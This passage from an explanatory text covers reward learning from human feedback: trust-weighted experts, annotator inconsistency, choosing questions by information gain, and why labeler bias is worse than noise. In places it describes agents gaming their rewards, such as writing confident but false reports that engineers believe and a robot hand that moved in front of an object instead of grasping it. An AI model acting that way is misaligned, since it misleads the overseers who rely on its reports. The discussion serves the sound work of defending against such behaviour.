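*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to comparisons of whole attempts. Each expert has a trust value, which replaces β in the model of comparisons and can be negative. An expert with a value of 0 chooses at random, and one with a value of −1 prefers the worse attempt as often as an expert with a value of 1 prefers the better one. During training, an expert's trust rises when her choices match the current rewards, shrinks towards 0 when her choices are unrelated to those rewards, and becomes negative when she regularly disagrees with them. The experts don't need to judge the same pairs.

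The method has a built-in ambiguity. If every reward and every trust value changes sign, all the probabilities stay the same, so the data fit three experts being right and one being wrong as well as they fit the reverse. The researchers resolve this by starting with equal trust in everyone and all rewards at zero, so that the first updates follow the majority.

In tests with three reliable experts and one who tended to prefer the worse attempt, this starting point led to the correct rewards in all 200 runs, compared with only 36% of runs that started with large random rewards. With one reliable expert and three who preferred the worse attempt, the method learned the reversed rewards every time. Across many mixtures of ten experts, it succeeded in about 99% of runs when reliable experts outnumbered those with reversed preferences.

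The method also improved the performance of trained agents. On a simulated robot-arm task with one reversed expert among four, it reached a success rate of about 85%, compared with 100% for an agent trained on the true reward. A standard method that treated all four experts as equally reliable learned almost nothing, and a method that filtered out suspicious comparisons reached about half the new method's success rate.

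All of these experts were simulated, and few real engineers consistently prefer the worse attempt. A more realistic danger is that most of the engineers share a bias. Suppose three of four regularly believe confident but false reports from the agent, while the fourth checks the logs. The method treats the majority's view as correct, so it lowers the careful engineer's trust value each time she disagrees. If she disagreed often enough, it would start reversing her answers. Hosseini and colleagues warn of a similar problem with legitimate minority views. Their method also gives each expert only one trust value, so it can't account for someone who is reliable about databases but not web pages.

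### Inconsistency as a warning sign

Another way to find doubtful labels is to see where annotators contradict themselves. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for contradictions in two datasets of people's ratings on 100-point scales. One person gave ratings of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions to the same exchange, in which a user says hello and the model offers help. Another gave the maximum harm rating to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a similar request in different words.

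The researchers argue that there are different kinds of such answers, which need different remedies. They examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different ratings to an identical exchange. In 25, they judged that the content, such as the greeting, offered no basis for a stable preference. They would exclude these answers or give them less weight. In another 14, the person could reasonably have focused on different aspects at different times. For example, a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model may look balanced one day and evasive the next. For these cases, the researchers suggest improving the question. Four more seemed to come from confusion or careless reading, and one from a real but unsettled opinion.

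Filtering out inconsistent annotators can change the results considerably. In the dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators gave ratings 13.2 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency in this dataset therefore came with a systematic difference in ratings, which adding more annotators would not have cancelled out.

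But this doesn't show that the filtered verdicts are more accurate. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself, so the scale may explain part of the link between consistency and severe ratings. Some apparent contradictions are also legitimate. The researchers counted a difference of 15 points or more between similar prompts as an inconsistency, yet in four of the seven pairs of harm prompts, they judged that one prompt deserved a higher rating. They also didn't test whether filtering produces a better reward model. When Kreutzer and colleagues kept only consistent translation raters, their trained system didn't change, and dropping too many rubric criteria made a medical model worse.

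Re-examining contradictory labels is therefore more useful than deleting them. A developer could show each engineer a few trajectories twice, ask about any she judges differently the second time, and find out whether she made a mistake or the question was unclear. Repeating trajectories won't reveal an engineer who misreads the question the same way every time. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will look perfectly consistent.

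### Choosing the question

The developer can also avoid some errors by not asking questions that the expert can't answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that has to learn how fast a person would like it to move, when any speed from 0 to 10 metres per second seems equally likely. Asking whether she prefers 4.9 or 5.1 splits the possibilities in half, so a correct answer would rule out as much as possible, but she can't tell the two speeds apart.

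The researchers choose questions by their *expected information gain*, which is the mutual information between the person's answer and the unknown reward. If q is her answer to question Q and θ stands for what she wants, the gain is

$$I(\theta; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\left[H(q \mid \theta, Q)\right]$$

The first term measures how uncertain the robot is about the person's answer. The second measures how uncertain the robot would still be if it knew what she wanted, averaged over everything she might want. The person can answer a good question confidently, but the robot can't predict her answer.

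For a rough calculation, suppose her reward falls by 1 for every metre per second away from her ideal speed and her β is 1. The robot's uncertainty is 1 bit for any symmetrical pair of speeds. If she compares 4.9 with 5.1 metres per second, her answer is almost a coin flip whatever her ideal speed is, so the second term is 0.993 bits and the gain is 0.007 bits. If she compares 2 with 8, the second term is about 0.24 bits and the gain is 0.76 bits, roughly a hundred times as much.

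This is consistent with the earlier result that comparisons of nearly equal attempts are the most informative, because that result concerned refining an estimate that is already good. A developer who knows little learns most from a pair whose difference could be large in either direction, and nothing from a pair he already knows to be equal.

An older method, *volume removal*, tries to rule out as many possible reward functions as it can. Bıyık and colleagues prove that, by this criterion, a question offering two identical options is at least as good as any other. In user studies with 15 people in simulations and 12 on a real robot, participants found the questions chosen by information gain easier. They also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions in both tasks where the researchers tested this.

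The method also gives a rule for when to stop. If c(Q) is the cost of a question in bits, the program should stop when

$$\max_Q \left[I(\theta; q \mid Q) - c(Q)\right] < 0$$

Information from different answers overlaps, so if no single question is worth the expert's time now, no series of questions will be. A developer who requires at least 0.3 bits of information from 20 minutes of an engineer's time should stop when comparing the best remaining pair of trajectories is expected to yield less.

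The calculation depends on having the right β. If the program overestimates people's reliability, it will ask questions that are too fine-grained and give the answers too much weight. The calculation is also easier for robots whose reward depends on a few known features than for coding agents, where nobody can list everything that makes an attempt good.

In more recent work, the learning system also chooses which teacher to ask. According to Hosseini and colleagues, Barnett and colleagues (2023) used known differences in teachers' reliability to decide who should answer each question, and Freedman and colleagues (2026) let the program infer the teachers' characteristics as it went along.

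### Finer answers to well-chosen questions

A system that chooses good questions must still decide how detailed the answers should be. Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback*, let people compare two robot movements with a slider running from a strong preference for one to a strong preference for the other. People differ in how large a difference it takes for them to move the slider all the way to one end, so the program estimated this threshold for each person.

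In a driving simulation, the researchers compared the slider with a three-way choice that included "about equal". The table shows how closely the learned reward matched the true one after 20 questions, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match.

| How the program chose questions | Three-way choice | Slider |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| To limit the worst possible mistake | 0.67 | 0.76 |
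| By information gain | 0.77 | 0.86 |

Sliders with random questions did almost as well as three-way choices with the best questions. But the noise in the simulated people's slider positions had a standard deviation of only 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, while pilot trials with real people suggested 0.35. With noise of 0.35, by the earlier formula for rounding, a slider with only five positions would keep roughly 85% of the information.

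In two studies with 18 and 14 people, the robot predicted new answers better after learning from sliders than from three-way choices. The new answers were also slider positions, which may have favoured the slider method. Participants found the choices easier and didn't rate the robot's final behaviour significantly differently between the two methods. Wilde and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too simple to show a difference, since a robot can choose the best available movement even if its estimate of the reward is imperfect.

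### Letting the expert say she can't tell

An expert who has to answer every question will sometimes guess, and her guesses look the same as her other answers. Suppose an engineer can judge 60% of attempts with 95% accuracy, knows which ones those are, and guesses on the rest. If she has to answer every time, she is right 77% of the time and each verdict carries 0.22 bits of information. If she can say "I can't tell", each attempt she reads yields 0.43 bits on average, because the developer knows which answers to rely on.

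"I can't tell" is different from "about equal". In the model that Bıyık and colleagues use, "about equal" is evidence that the difference in reward is small. With δ as the smallest difference that a person notices,

$$P(A) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(\delta + R(B) - R(A))}, \qquad P(\text{equal}) = (e^{2\delta}-1)\,P(A)\,P(B)$$

If δ is 1 and the attempts are equally good, an engineer says "equal" 46% of the time. If A leads by 3, she says "equal" 10% of the time and chooses B by mistake only 1.8% of the time, compared with 4.7% if she can't answer "equal". In the researchers' simulations, offering this option consistently reduced wrong answers. But if she says "equal" because she doesn't understand the code, her answer will wrongly train the reward model to score the attempts similarly. She needs separate buttons for "equal" and "I don't understand the code."

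Engineers may also skip an attempt because judging it takes effort. If they skip the subtle failures, the reward model will learn only from the obvious ones. A developer should therefore check which attempts engineers skip and, where possible, supply the missing evidence or ask a specialist.

The developer could also ask everyone a coarse question first and ask for detail only where they agree. Nobody seems to have tested this directly for agents, but *LongRCA Bench* suggests how it might work. In that paper, students who blamed different roles for a failure almost never chose the same step, so asking for the step only when the roles matched would have skipped a third of the cases and lost almost none of the steps on which students agreed.

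Agreement on the step would also have risen from 40% to 59%, but this rise is partly automatic, because two people who choose the same step will nearly always blame the same role. It therefore doesn't show that the remaining labels are more accurate. If students were asked for the step later, they would have to reread a long trajectory. It may take less work to collect the role and the step together, use the step when the roles match, and have the students discuss the other cases.

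### Why bias is worse than noise

Reinforcement learning makes any behaviour that earns a high reward more common, whether the reward reflects good work or an error in the reward model. Noise and bias therefore have different effects.

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 equally good attempts, and the reward model's scores for them have independent errors with a standard deviation of half a point. The attempt with the highest score will be overrated by about 1.6 points on average, because it is the one with the largest upward error. An agent can therefore exploit noise too, if the reward model has learned from too few labels. Noise slows learning, but more labels can make up for it, since four times as many labels roughly halve both the errors and the overrating.

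More labels don't remove bias, because the reward model learns to reproduce it more exactly. Suppose engineers unknowingly add 0.2 points for each extra point of confidence in an agent's final report. In the first batch of attempts, the reports all sound about equally confident, so the bias hardly matters. But if the same amount of training could raise either the real quality of the work by 0.1 points or the confidence of the report by a full point, the first change would earn 0.1 more reward and the second 0.2 more, so training will favour confidence. A bias that was almost invisible in the original labels can then dominate what the agent learns. A real example is the simulated robot hand, described by Casper and colleagues, that learned to move in front of the object instead of grasping it.

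Hosseini and colleagues observed a similar contrast when simulated experts judged a walking task. With two reliable experts and three who answered at random, agents earned an average reward of only 263 after 500 comparisons, but performed well after 3,000 to 5,000. When experts with reversed preferences dominated, extra comparisons didn't improve performance in the same way. Human biases usually affect only some judgements and may be harder to notice than these complete reversals.

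Collecting new labels on the agent's latest work also helps more with noise than with bias. A new judgement will probably correct a score that was high by luck, but if the score was high because the agent's report was convincing, the same engineers are likely to be convinced again. The developer then needs an outside check, such as hidden tests, to discover the mistake.

A more detailed question can also help. If engineers have to name the command whose output shows that the bug is gone, they can't rely on the agent's report alone.
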